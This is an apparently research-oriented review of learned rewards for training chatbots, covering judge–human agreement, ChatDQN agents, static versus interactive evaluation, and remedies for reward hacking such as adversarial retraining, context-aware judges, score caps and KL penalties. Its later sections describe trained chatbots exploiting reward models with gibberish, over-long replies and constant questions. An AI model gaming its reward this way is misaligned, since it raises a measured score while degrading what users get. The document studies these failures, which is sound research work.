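In recent studies of dialogue, agreement between language models and people ranges from almost none to almost complete. *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (2026) found very high correlations for both ratings and rankings. *StoryMI* (2026), which generates therapy conversations, found correlations of 0.33 for how deeply a conversation explored the issues and 0.36 for whether it made progress, but below 0.10 for coherence, naturalness, empathy and adherence to the therapeutic method. The human raters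 agreed well with each other on adherence, so noise in their ratings cannot explain that result. One possible reason is that repetition and lack of depth are visible in the text, while judging adherence takes expert knowledge.

Gandhi and colleagues checked their judges before using them as rewards. On 50 examples from DailyDialog, scores from the strongest judge, Claude Opus 4.5, correlated with human ratings at 0.34 for intentionality and 0.35 for style, even after extensive work on the prompt. With so few examples, each correlation has a margin of error of about ±0.25. The researchers therefore rewarded only similarity in meaning and completeness of information, but this still led to the long, over-polite speeches.

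A reward learned from human ratings may not be usable either. *On the Use of Linguistic Features for the Evaluation of Generative Dialogue* (Berlot-Attwell and Rudzicz, 2021) describes two models that learned from such ratings. ADEM had a correlation of 0.436 with ratings of single replies, but other researchers could make it give wrong scores by reversing or jumbling the words. AutoJudge reached 0.577, yet its developers could not use it as a reward for reinforcement learning. It separated good replies from bad ones when they came from trained chatbots, but it misjudged some other kinds of bad reply. A correlation calculated on existing replies does not show how well a model will score the new ones that a chatbot may produce during training.

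### Real users of a single chatbot

The 2019 study lacks a comparison within one system. *Automatic Evaluation of Open-Domain Real Conversations* (Conforto-López, Estecha-Garitagoitia and colleagues, 2026) provides one for other measures. It uses about 13,000 conversations between Alexa users and one team's chatbot from the fifth Alexa Prize contest. Each user rated the whole conversation from 1 to 5, and the researchers kept only conversations with at least five turns. All the ratings are for the same chatbot, so differences between systems cannot raise the correlation. Each conversation has a single rating from its user, so the ratings are not averaged over judges.

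The table gives Pearson correlations on about 1,300 conversations reserved for the final test, except in the first row, where the figure comes from cross-validation on the remaining conversations.

| Method | Correlation with users' ratings |
|---|---|
| Panel of Experts, a model trained on public dialogue datasets | −0.05 |
| Language model with a written rating guide | 0.23 |
| Language model after training on users' ratings | 0.26 |
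| Conversation length and six warning signs or good signs | 0.31 |
| Panel of Experts after training on users' ratings | 0.33 |
| All the trained methods and features combined | 0.40 |

The Panel of Experts was trained on five datasets, including one based on Persona-Chat, but was useless here until it was given some of these users' ratings. With only the written guide, the language model, which had 7 billion parameters, mostly gave ratings of 2 or 3 and never a 5. The researchers suspect it was comparing this 2023 chatbot with better, more recent ones. They did not test larger models, which might have done better.

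A simple model that used only conversation length and six signs, such as the user getting angry, correcting the chatbot or getting stuck in a loop, did better than the trained language model. Most of these signs depend on how the user reacts to the chatbot. Transcripts of two people talking may contain few examples of them, and a reward based only on who wrote each reply doesn't take them into account.

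Even the combined method explains only about 16% of the variation in ratings (0.404²). It still clearly improves on the model that Serban's team trained in 2017 to predict Alexa users' scores, which had a rank correlation of 0.19. Some of the remaining variation is probably unpredictable from a transcript, because two users can have much the same conversation and rate it differently. Conforto-López and colleagues do not estimate how much, so it is unclear how close a correlation of 0.40 is to the best possible result.

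## What chatbots learned from human-likeness rewards

In two studies published in 2019, Cuayáhuitl and colleagues used the +1/−1 rule to train chatbots called ChatDQN agents. The agents learned to recognise the real reply fairly well in conversations they had trained on, but much less well in new ones. The best result on new conversations came from a group of 100 agents, with a reward predictor choosing among them.

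### Choosing a kind of reply

A ChatDQN agent takes speaker B's place in a Persona-Chat transcript. At each turn it picks a reply from a list rather than writing one. The list contains B's real reply and some distractors, which are random lines from other conversations. The paper on clustered actions used two distractors per turn, and the paper on ensembles used 19.

The training method, Q-learning, estimates a value for every possible action, so it needs a limited set of actions. The researchers therefore sorted the training sentences into 100 clusters. They averaged the word vectors in each sentence and grouped sentences whose averages were close together. One cluster has mostly sentences about food, though it also contains "i do a pet fish". Another is about dogs and cats, and a third has greetings.

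A network reads the conversation so far and outputs 100 values, one per cluster. The agent's action is to choose the highest-valued cluster that contains at least one candidate reply. If several candidates belong to that cluster, the system picks one at random. The agent can therefore learn that a line about a horror film usually leads to a reply about films or books rather than dogs, but it cannot tell a good remark about films from a strange one. If all clusters were equally common, an agent that always chose the right cluster would still pick the real reply from a list of 20 only 91% of the time.

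The value Q(s, a) estimates the cumulative reward from choosing cluster a in state s and choosing as well as possible afterwards. After each choice, the program calculates a target

y = r + γ max Q̂(s′, a′),

where r is the +1 or −1 just received, s′ is the conversation after the partner's next line, and γ is 0.99. The maximum is over the clusters on the next list. Q̂ is an older copy of the network, which the program refreshes every 10,000 steps. At the last turn, y is simply r. The network's weights θ then change by

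α [y − Q(s, a)] ∇Q(s, a),

where α is a small learning rate, so the estimate rises if it was below the target and falls if it was above. Early in training the agent often picks at random, which lets it discover the value of clusters it would otherwise ignore.

For example, suppose the agent is at the seventh of eight turns and the best value at the last turn is 0.6. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 0.6 = 1.59 if it picks the real reply and −1 + 0.99 × 0.6 = −0.41 if it picks a distractor. The last turn adds about 0.59 either way, because the partner's next line and the next list of replies do not depend on the choice. The choice affects the next turn only by staying in the history, where a wrong reply may make the next choice slightly harder. The best policy is close to picking the reply most likely to be real at every turn, so reinforcement learning's main advantage, giving up some reward now for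 more later, hardly matters here.

### A reward that counts correct picks

The agents trained directly on the +1/−1 rule, since the program could always identify the real candidate. The reward predictor was not used to train them.

An agent that picks the real reply in a fraction p of T turns earns a total reward of R = T(2p − 1), the same as a corrupted dialogue with that share of real replies. Solving for p gives p = (1 + R/T)/2. In the paper on ensembles, always choosing the real reply earned an average of 7.78 on the 999 test conversations, so T is 7.78. The table converts the other rewards to values of p and compares them with the accuracy that Cuayáhuitl and colleagues report separately as Recall@1.

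| System | Average reward | Accuracy calculated from reward | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the real reply | 7.78 | 100% | 100% |
| Ensemble of 100 agents | −2.89 | 31.4% | 31.7% |
| Seq2Seq, trained to predict the next line | −5.70 | 13.4% | 13.2% |
| Single agent | −6.48 | 8.4% | 8.3% |
| Random choice | −7.06 | 4.6% | 4.6% |

The reward and the accuracy are thus the same result on two scales. An agent that picked the real reply half the time would get a reward of 0, and even the ensemble picked the wrong reply in more than two thirds of turns. The single agent did worse than Seq2Seq, which was trained without the reward.

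Much simpler systems had already done as well as the ensemble. *Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (Zhang, Dinan and colleagues, 2018), which introduced Persona-Chat, also tested models on finding the real reply among 19 random ones. Without access to the speakers' personas, a method that looks for similar messages in the training data was right 21.4% of the time, a model that compares sums of word vectors 31.8%, and the best model 34.9%. The comparison is approximate because the dataset sizes suggest that Cuayáhuitl and colleagues tested on conversations that Zhang's team had reserved for validation.

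The single agent may have done poorly partly because the reward discards information. A ranking model learns at every turn which candidate was real. A ChatDQN agent learns this only when it happens to pick the real reply, which at first is about one turn in 20. Otherwise it gets −1, which rules out one cluster but doesn't show which of the others was right.

Higher accuracy does not necessarily make a better chatbot. Zhang and colleagues raised the accuracy of their best ranking model from 34.9% to 51.1% by giving it a persona. But when crowd workers chatted with each version in 100 conversations, they rated the one with a persona less engaging, at an average of 3.50 out of 5 against 3.88 without it. *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (2019) describes a later contest on the same dataset, in which one team won the automatic evaluation by a significant margin but came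 second with human judges.

### What the reward predictor contributed

To build the ensemble, Cuayáhuitl and colleagues sorted the training conversations into 100 clusters and trained one agent on each, with about 180 conversations per agent. At test time, every agent makes its own choices, the reward predictor estimates each agent's total reward, and the system uses the agent with the highest estimate.

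The learned predictor influenced a chatbot's behaviour only at this step. No agent adjusted its choices to raise the predicted reward, and every reply the predictor scored was written by a person, like the replies in its training data. The experiments therefore give little evidence about how accurate the predictor would remain if an agent were trained to maximise the predicted reward.

The predictor may explain much of the ensemble's advantage. According to the paper, training an ensemble is essential to outperform a single agent. But choosing the best of 100 attempts helps even if the attempts are poor. If 100 agents picked replies at random and independently in an eight-turn conversation, with 20 candidates per turn, the average agent would get 0.4 replies right and the best would get about 2.5 of the eight (31%). A perfect predictor could therefore match the ensemble by choosing among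 untrained agents.

The real predictor makes mistakes, so the agents' training probably did help. Having the same predictor choose among 100 agents that pick at random could show how much it helped, but the paper's comparison doesn't include this test.

### Familiar and unfamiliar conversations

The paper on clustered actions shows more clearly what individual agents learned. Cuayáhuitl and colleagues sorted the training conversations into 20 clusters, trained an agent on each, and trained one more on all 17,877 conversations. They did this twice, with 100 and with 300 numbers per word vector, for a total of 42 agents. With three candidates per turn, picking at random would be right a third of the time.

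On training conversations, the agents earned an average reward of 3.3 with the smaller vectors and 3.7 with the larger ones. On unseen conversations, they averaged about −1.3 with both, compared with −2.6 for random choice. The following table separates the agents trained on one cluster from those trained on all the data. Its accuracies are approximate because they are calculated from the rewards and the average number of turns.

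| Agent | Reward, training conversations | Accuracy | Reward, unseen conversations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster, 100 numbers | 3.52 | 74% | −1.31 | 42% |
| One cluster, 300 numbers | 3.92 | 77% | −1.30 | 42% |
| All conversations, 100 numbers | −1.25 | 42% | −1.97 | 37% |
| All conversations, 300 numbers | −0.35 | 48% | −2.09 | 37% |
| Random choice | −2.41 | 34% | −2.55 | 34% |

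The agents trained on one cluster beat random choice by about 40 percentage points on training conversations but by only about 8 points on unseen ones, so most of what they had learned was specific to the training conversations.

The paper on ensembles reports a similarly large gap. Only 720 sentences appear in both the training and the test data, so nearly every test sentence is new to the agents. Cuayáhuitl and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because the training set is too small, and that chatbots may need millions of conversations rather than thousands. More data might well help, but size cannot be the whole explanation, because Zhang's ranking models reached 32% to 35% on unseen conversations after training on Persona-Chat. Zhang's training set had 8,939 conversations, almost exactly half of the 17,877 in the file Cuayáhuitl and colleagues used, which supports the suspicion that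 the file contains each conversation twice.

More surprisingly, the agents trained on the full dataset did worse, even on unseen conversations. Cuayáhuitl and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's greater variation and conclude that chatbots should be trained on groups of similar conversations.

The amount of practice is another possible explanation. The paper lists 50,000 learning steps, and in its algorithm each step covers one turn of a conversation. An average cluster has about 6,600 turns, so an agent trained on one cluster could go through its data more than seven times. The full dataset has 131,431 turns, so an agent trained on everything would have seen fewer than 40% of them. That agent's low accuracy on its training conversations fits this explanation. Training every agent for the same number of passes through its data would separate the effect of practice from that of variation.

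The same problem may affect the paper on ensembles, which lists both 100,000 and 500,000 learning steps. The single agent would go through its data fewer than four times even with 500,000 steps, while an agent trained on one of the 100 clusters would go through its data about 76 times with 100,000 steps.

### The real reply is always on the list

ChatDQN's lists always contain a reply that a person gave at that point in the conversation, but a deployed chatbot has to choose among candidates that programs produce. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Response Selection for Open Domain Dialogue*, Hedayatnia, Jin and colleagues (2022) had annotators judge the candidates that an Alexa chatbot's programs produced for real users. No candidate was acceptable at 8,871 turns in the training data (about 52%) and at about 18% of turns in the smaller test set. The +1/−1 rule cannot teach an agent what to do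 when no candidate is acceptable.

Hedayatnia and colleagues then left these turns out and trained the same ranking model on different kinds of bad reply. When the bad replies were random lines from other conversations, the model ranked an acceptable candidate first in 48.8% of test turns. Random choice would have done so in roughly 39%, judging by the numbers of good and bad candidates. Training on the annotators' labels raised the figure to 65.9%, or 62.8% with only one good reply per turn, so most of the improvement came from realistic bad replies. ChatDQN learns to reject random lines, which is only a small part of learning to choose between plausible replies.

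### The partner never reacts

The partner's lines come from the transcript, whatever the agent picks. In one conversation from the human evaluation, B says they are a software engineer at Boeing, and A answers "wow! i am actually pregnant too". A wrong pick earns the agent 2 points fewer than the right one, but the partner never gets confused, asks what it meant or ends the conversation. The agent therefore cannot learn to recover from a misunderstanding. The human judges read finished transcripts, so they did not test the agents in live conversation either.

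The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) calls an evaluation static if the model's replies don't influence how later turns are produced. In *TurnFlow*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much static evaluation can distort results. They had language models help a simulated user whose requirements changed during the conversation, and looked at scenarios where one model passed and another failed. They then replayed the user's lines from one model's conversation to the other model. The model that had failed passed in 45.8% of cases when given lines recorded with the successful model. The model that had passed failed in 54.2% of cases when given lines recorded with the failing model. When a model got lines from its own earlier conversation, the result changed in only 3.6% of cases. A user's recorded lines therefore depend partly on who the user was talking to, and in Persona-Chat that was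 always a person.

A related problem, which Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Regressing the Relative Future*, is that training on fixed histories turns conversation into a series of one-step choices, each following turns that some other policy produced. In use, the chatbot meets histories that it has helped to create, so a low training error does not guarantee good conversations. ChatDQN has this problem only in part, because its own picks stay in the history. It therefore trains on histories that include its mistakes, but never on anyone's response to them.

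Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, derive a limit on how much this mismatch can cost. If J is a policy's expected total reward over H turns, π′ is the policy behind the transcripts and π is the learned one, then

|J(π) − J(π′)| ≤ R_max Σ (H − i) εᵢ,

where i runs from 0 to H − 1, R_max is the largest possible reward per turn, and εᵢ measures how much the two policies' reply probabilities differ at turn i. Early differences have more weight because they can affect every later turn. If the difference is ε at every turn, the sum is εH(H + 1)/2, which is 36ε for eight turns and 136ε for 16. Doubling the length of the conversation thus nearly quadruples the limit. This is a worst case, and a patient partner who corrects the chatbot may keep the actual loss well below it.

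The usual remedy is to let the agent talk to a simulated user during training. Gao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way, and it outperformed a 70-billion-parameter model in long conversations with a simulated user. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes a system that trains a user simulator, then keeps it fixed while training the agent with it.

But a poor simulator can be worse than a transcript. Wang and colleagues trained a small language model to tutor students in mathematics and to help users edit documents. They scored edits by BLEU overlap with the intended document.

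| Training | Mathematics, accuracy | Editing, BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 32.2 |
| Fixed histories | 85.0% | 33.8 |
| Simulated user following a prompt | 89.3% | 26.1 |
| Simulated user trained on example conversations | 91.5% | 34.6 |

Wang and colleagues report that simulators that only follow a prompt tend to accept wrong answers or give the solution away, so the agent learns to exploit them. Training the simulator on example conversations helped in both tasks, although in the editing task its small advantage over fixed histories is within the variation between runs. Another language model played the user in those conversations, so the results do not show that the simulator behaves like a person.

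ChatDQN could not simply switch to a simulated user, because its +1/−1 rule needs a transcript to show which reply is real. Once the simulated user reacts to what the agent said, the conversation departs from the transcript and there is no recorded reply to earn the +1. The reward would then have to come from a learned model, such as the reward predictor or a discriminator, and the agent would learn from a reward that includes that model's errors. Wang's two tasks avoid this problem because each has a known solution, so a program can still score the result when the conversation takes a new course.

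## How a trained agent exploits errors in the reward, and what limits it

Every learned reward gives some bad replies high scores. In a fixed set of test conversations, these mistakes may be too rare to matter. They matter much more in training, because each update makes high-scoring replies more likely, including those scored highly by mistake. If the reward predictor overrates a certain kind of bad reply, the chatbot will drift towards that kind of reply. This drift, which raises the measured reward without improving quality, is called reward hacking.

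Suppose one in 10,000 of a chatbot's replies is nonsense that the predictor scores above every good reply. A test on 1,000 random replies has a 90% chance of containing no such nonsense, so the predictor will probably look sound. If the chatbot writes ten replies to each message and sends the highest-scoring one, it sends nonsense about once in 1,000 messages, but if it writes 10,000 replies each time, it sends nonsense 63% of the time. Reinforcement learning may need fewer attempts, because once the chatbot produces such a reply, the next update makes similar ones more likely.

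Ordinary noise does less harm. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a predicted reward that equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. The share of any gain in predicted reward that is real is then

Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(noise)).

If the two variances are equal, a reply that scores 2 points above average is really about 1 point better than average. A higher score still means a better reply on average. Training makes a chatbot worse only if the errors are concentrated among the highest-scoring replies, as in the nonsense example.

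### How the true reward rises and falls

Measuring the true reward throughout training would take a huge number of human ratings. Gao, Schulman and Hilton instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses to written instructions, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller models and used the large model's score as the true reward.

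The true reward rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. The researchers call this *overoptimization*. They plotted it against the policy's drift from its starting point, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence

K = average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)),

where π is the trained policy, π₀ is the original one, and the average is over replies y that the trained policy writes. A policy that always gives a reply to which the original gave a probability of 0.01 has a K of log 100 = 4.6. With d = √K, two formulas fitted the true reward R:

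R = d(α − βd) for picking the best of n replies,

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constant α controls the initial rise and β the later fall. When the chatbot picks the best of n replies, K is log n − (n − 1)/n. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the true reward peaks at d = 2, which means picking the best of about 148 replies. With the best of 22,000, the gain is a quarter smaller than at the peak. The developer cannot tell from the small model's score that the peak has passed.

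Larger reward models and more data gave better results, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Larger policies gained less from the training than smaller ones, yet their true reward peaked at almost the same K.

Some newer methods train a chatbot directly on pairs of better and worse replies, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern for these methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the true reward. Correcting for reply length did not reduce the problem and may have made it worse.

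Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much drift a given amount of data can support. In their model, the true rewards of possible replies follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the data consist of M comparisons between two replies. The expected gain over the original policy is at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

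where p is the fraction of all possible replies that are relevant to a given message. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further drift cannot raise this limit, because the data contain no more information about which replies are better. If pM is 1,000, this happens at a K of about 7.6. With a thousand times as much data it happens at 14.5, and the largest possible gain is only 38% higher. The researchers then ran experiments in which a reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for people. A formula in which the gain grows with √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

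In the experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton and by Aouad and colleagues, the large reward model that defines the true reward also supplies the labels. For a reward learned from transcripts, the labels come from a rule, such as who wrote the reply. More transcripts help the predictor match the rule, but they don't help it detect where the rule's labels differ from the quality of the replies. Large datasets should therefore do less to prevent exploitation of such a reward than these formulas suggest.

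### Retraining the classifier on every past attack

One remedy is to let a chatbot exploit the reward, collect the results and train the reward to reject them. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *An Adversarially-Learned Turing Test for Dialog Generation Models*, did this with a classifier that distinguished human replies on Reddit from those of a chatbot called DialoGPT. They alternated two phases:

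1. **Attack.** A generator trains by reinforcement learning to raise the classifier's score, while the classifier stays fixed. The phase ends when the classifier's accuracy has dropped below a threshold or the generator has used up its training steps.
2. **Defence.** The classifier trains on replies from this attacker and all earlier ones, until it is accurate enough on each attacker's replies or has used up its own steps.

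Asked "Why does anything exist?", the attacker in round 5 gave a mock-biblical answer that began "Thou doth not know Jesus his brother" and ended in gibberish. It fooled the classifier, which had seen nothing like it in training. By round 40, the attacker gave an odd answer that did address the question, beginning "Man, as an Buddhist, that answer is, in fact, no."

The generator is reset to its original weights before each attack. Without this reset, a generator that had learned to write gibberish was hard to train back towards grammatical sentences. The classifier also has to keep training on old attacks. If it trains only on the latest generator's replies, it can lose the ability to recognise exploits that the generator no longer uses.

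Some attackers found a style of reply that fooled the classifier after almost any message. To prevent this, the researchers added a second classifier, trained to tell the real reply from a random one, and used the geometric mean of the two scores, √(s₁s₂). A reply that scores 0.9 for sounding human and 0.1 for fitting the conversation gets 0.3 instead of the 0.5 it would get from an ordinary average.

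The table compares three versions of the classifier. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Source of the machine replies | Trained once | Retrained on the latest attacker | Retrained on all attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker with the lowest accuracy | 51.8% | 41.0% | 85.3% |
| DialoGPT, most likely words | 80.7% | 54.4% | 87.7% |
| DialoGPT, sampled words | 45.8% | 48.2% | 69.5% |
| GPT-3, most likely words | 69.9% | 78.0% | 85.7% |
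| GPT-3, sampled words | 46.0% | 58.9% | 62.6% |
| Program that repeats an earlier line | 97.7% | 81.6% | 96.7% |

Retraining the classifier on replies from all the attackers helped most against those same attackers. GPT-3's replies were not in the training data, and the classifier was still wrong more than a third of the time when GPT-3 sampled its words. Retraining therefore removes known exploits reliably but protects less well against unfamiliar text.

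From about round 30, the classifier's accuracy stayed above 75% even after a new attack. This is good evidence that it resists this kind of generator with this much training, though a stronger generator might still fool it. The experiment measured only how well the classifier recognised machine-written text. Gao, Zhang and colleagues did not use the final classifier to train a chatbot for people to rate, so its effect on the quality of conversation is unknown.

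### Giving the judge the conversation

A trained agent can exploit errors in a large language model's judgments as well as in a small classifier's. For *Echo-N1*, a companion chatbot with 32 billion parameters, Zhang and colleagues first prompted existing language models to judge whether a text came from a person, and used the verdict as the reward. The reward kept rising while the chatbot's outputs grew strange. In one example from the paper, a speech against "secular morality" turns into a string of compliments and ends by repeating the word "you". Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled it human with a confidence of 95 out of 100. Its explanation attributed the repetition to strong emotion and treated the text's imperfection as a sign of authenticity.

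The researchers saved such outputs as a test set of hard cases and trained their own judge on three kinds of data:

- **Replies without context**, each labelled according to whether a person or a language model wrote it.
- **Replies in context**, made by taking human conversations and randomly replacing the final reply with one from a language model.
- **Replies in shuffled contexts**, made by swapping the last user message between two conversations and leaving the replies in place, so that they no longer fit.

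The shuffled examples work much like the random replacements of 2018, except that the user's message moves instead of the reply. They train the judge to detect whether a reply makes sense in context.

The researchers compared a judge that reads only the reply with one that also reads the conversation.

| Judge | Accuracy, ordinary test | Accuracy, hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.1% | 12.5% |
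| GPT-5 | 43.7% | 28.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.7% | 32.3% |
| Trained judge, reply only | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| Trained judge, reply and conversation | 89.5% | 31.3% |

Training with the judge that reads only the reply led to severe reward hacking, even though that judge looks like the best choice in this table. The chatbot learned to write replies that sounded natural but ignored the logic of the conversation, which this judge could not detect. Zhang and colleagues found only the judge with access to the conversation usable, even though it missed more than two thirds of the hard cases.

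The hard cases came from a chatbot that had exploited a different judge, so they show whether a new judge shares the old one's weaknesses but not which other weaknesses it has. The most direct test is to train a chatbot against the new judge and read the chatbot's replies. Zhang and colleagues did this and describe what they saw, but they do not report how often each chatbot's replies failed to fit the conversation, so the size of the benefit from context is unclear.

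Reinforcement learning added little to the final chatbot's human-likeness. On a public benchmark for role-playing chatbots, the original model scored 2.85 for human-likeness. The score rose to 3.08 after the model learned to imitate example conversations, and to 3.12 after reinforcement learning, which rewarded both empathy and human-likeness.

The empathy reward showed again that accuracy on test examples is a poor guide to how a reward will behave in training. WorldPM, a reward model that outputs a single number, picked the preferred answer in 98% of test pairs. A judge that writes out its reasoning before choosing got 93.3% on a stricter test, where it had to choose correctly with the answers in either order. But when the researchers trained a chatbot on WorldPM's scores, its replies soon grew to the maximum permitted length. The preferred answers in the training data had usually been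 the longer ones. Training with the reasoning judge caused no similar spike in length.

Two changes to WorldPM's reward delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. The first rewarded the chatbot according to how likely its reply was to beat a fixed reference answer, which moved the start of the hacking from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000. The second replaced the continuous score with a win or loss. With either change, a developer would still need to watch the replies and stop training in time.

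### Capping the reward for seeming human

*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* describes Turing-RL, a method for training a language model to write the next message of a particular user. A large language model acts as the judge. It reads some of the user's earlier conversations, the current conversation, the user's real message and the simulated one. It then gives a score s from 1 to 7, where 1 means the real message seems much more likely to be the user's, 4 means no preference, and 7 means the simulated message seems much more likely.

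In early experiments, the judge came to rate simulated messages as substantially more human than the real ones. The researchers took this as a sign of reward hacking and capped the score at 5:

reward = (min{s, 5} − 1) / 6.

The reward is capped at 0.67, so scores of 5, 6 and 7 all earn the same amount, while a score of 4 earns 0.5. Suppose one simulator always scores 5 and another scores 3 half the time and 7 the other half. Both would average 0.67 without the cap, but with it the second averages only 0.5, because scores above 5 no longer make up for unconvincing messages.

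Even with the cap, the simulator gets a higher reward for a score of 5 than for a 4, so training still pushes it to seem slightly more human than the person. The reward is also the same whether a 5 comes from good imitation or from a flaw in the judge. The paper does not compare training with and without the cap, so it doesn't measure how much the cap helps.

The researchers also penalised messages that were much longer or shorter than the real one. In chat, a simulated message gets no penalty if it is between 0.6 and 1.4 times the real length. If the real message has 20 words, a simulated message of 12 to 28 words gets no penalty, while one of 6 or 56 words gets a penalty of 0.2. This rules out the simplest exploit, which is to write long replies because the discriminator scores them higher, as Kannan and Vinyals found theirs did. The penalty doesn't prevent other exploits, and it can't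 be used when a chatbot is talking to a live user, because there is no real message to compare with.

### What a second judge and human raters found

Claude Sonnet 4.6, a different language model from the training judge, evaluated the finished simulators. An improvement that depended on a quirk of the training judge should disappear with a new judge. Turing-RL's improvement remained, and it scored highest on both datasets, one of chats with AI assistants and one of Reddit discussions. This is useful evidence, but different language models can make the same mistakes. In the Echo-N1 tests, models from three companies all accepted most of the hard cases as human.

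The researchers therefore recruited 360 people. Each participant read some of a user's earlier messages, then saw two possible next messages and chose the one they thought the user had written. For each simulator and dataset, six people made this choice for each of 100 users, giving 600 choices. The table shows how often they chose the simulated message, with margins of error between 0.045 and 0.061.

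| Training | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Plus a reward for similarity to the real message | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Plus the Turing reward | 0.57 | 0.50 |

A simulator that behaves exactly like the user would score 0.5 on chat. The paper treats 0.57 as the best result, and the difference from the other two simulators is statistically significant. But at 0.57, someone who always chose the message that seemed *less* like the user's would find the real one 57% of the time, so the simulated messages are still distinguishable from real ones.

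A likely reason is that participants chose the message that best fitted the user's earlier ones, while real people often do something less typical. In an example from the paper, the real user changes the subject and every model keeps to the old one. A simulator that behaves more typically than the person it imitates may mislead a developer who uses it to test how a chatbot copes with real users.

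By this standard, the Turing reward did not improve the chat simulator, which was already at 0.49 after imitation alone. On Reddit, it improved the rate from 0.41 to 0.50, but the reward for similarity did equally well.

As with adversarial success, a rate of 0.5 can come from guessing. Reddit discussions were longer and took more time to judge. In a comparison of majority votes on 50 users per dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the real message at least as often as the participants in most conditions. The paper therefore treats the human study as a check on broad trends, especially for Reddit.

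### Penalising drift from a base model

The most common general-purpose remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward for drifting from the model that training started with. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) tested this on chatbots for open-ended conversation in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. Their reward measured user reactions such as cheerful words, laughter or long messages, and added points when the chatbot asked a question.

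Without a penalty, the chatbot exploited the points for questions. It asked one in every turn and always used the maximum of 30 tokens, producing phrases such as "where did you say to me?" The researchers then trained chatbots to maximise

(reward / c) − K,

where K is the KL divergence from the base model and c sets the balance between the two terms. For a single word, the penalty is log π − log p, where π is the chatbot's probability for the word and p is the base model's. If the chatbot gives a word a probability of 0.5 and the base model gives it 0.001, the penalty is log 500 = 6.2. Strings of words that the base model would hardly ever write therefore become expensive.

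The chatbots with this penalty wrote plausible, polite and cheerful sentences, and people who talked to them rated them higher than the unpenalised version. They drew more positive reactions from users than the base model did, but did not get better quality ratings.

In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment with about three times as much data and 80 new participants. Each participant chatted with a bot for at least six turns and rated it on five scales of 1 to 7, for a total of 5 to 35. The table gives the reward as a standardised score, where higher means more positive reactions from users.

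| Chatbot | Total human rating | Reward from users' reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 16.03 | −0.04 |
| Trained without a penalty | 8.70 | 0.01 |
| Trained with a penalty, standard Q-learning | 12.18 | 0.10 |
| Trained with a penalty, a softer form of Q-learning | 11.30 | 0.25 |

The penalty reversed roughly half of the drop in human ratings that training had caused, but the chatbots remained worse than the base model. The chatbot with the highest reward was not the one people rated highest. Diversity ratings fell the most, and all the trained chatbots repeated themselves more than the base model did.

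Errors in the reward may not be the only cause. These chatbots learned from a fixed set of conversations and could not try new replies during training. Q-learning in this setting tends to overestimate the value of replies that are rare or absent in the data, which could have hurt the chatbots even with a perfect reward. The penalty also counteracts this overestimation, so the experiment cannot show how much of the penalty's benefit came from limiting reward hacking.

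The experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton separate these effects better, because their policy kept generating new responses and getting scores for them. The true reward depended on how far the policy had drifted, whether or not there was a penalty, so adding the penalty had the same effect as stopping the training early. The researchers caution that this result may depend on the training settings, but it suggests that a drift penalty limits the damage from a bad reward without steering the policy towards better responses.

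Total drift is also an imperfect measure of how much behaviour has changed. If a base model ends 20% of its replies with a question, a chatbot that always does so can have a K of only log 5 = 1.6 per reply. A moderate penalty would prevent the gibberish of 2019 but might well allow this habit, which would irritate users within a few turns.

The choice of reward made a large difference to ratings even under the same penalty. In 2020, Jaques and colleagues also trained eight chatbots with one reward each. The chatbot rewarded for its own cheerfulness got a total rating of 12.05. The one rewarded for avoiding repetition got 15.48, the highest of the eight but still below the base model's 16.03.

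## Why a low prediction error does not guarantee a good policy

Suppose a reward predictor correctly gives every human reply a reward of 1 and every random reply −1. Its only mistake is to give 1 instead of −1 to one odd kind of reply, such as fluent nonsense. This kind makes up 0.1% of the test data, and human and random replies each make up half of the rest. The predictor's average error is 0.001 × 2 = 0.002, and its correlation with the true reward is 0.998.

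A policy that always gives the odd reply has a predicted reward of 1 per turn, the highest possible. Its true reward is −1 per turn, so its regret is 2 per turn, or 16 over eight turns. The test error weights each wrongly scored reply by how often it appears in the data, but the harm depends on how often the policy gives that reply.

### What limits the regret

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out how much a low error guarantees. For a given conversation so far, let

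- π₀(y) be the probability of reply y in the data used to measure the error,
- π(y) be the policy's probability of giving that reply,
- r(y) be its true reward and r̂(y) its predicted reward,
- ε² be the average of (r̂ − r)² over replies drawn from the data,
- C(π) be the average of π(y)/π₀(y) over replies drawn from the policy.

C(π) measures coverage. It is 1 if the policy matches the data and grows as the policy concentrates on replies that are rare in the data. The predictor's average error on the policy's own replies is at most √(C(π)ε²).

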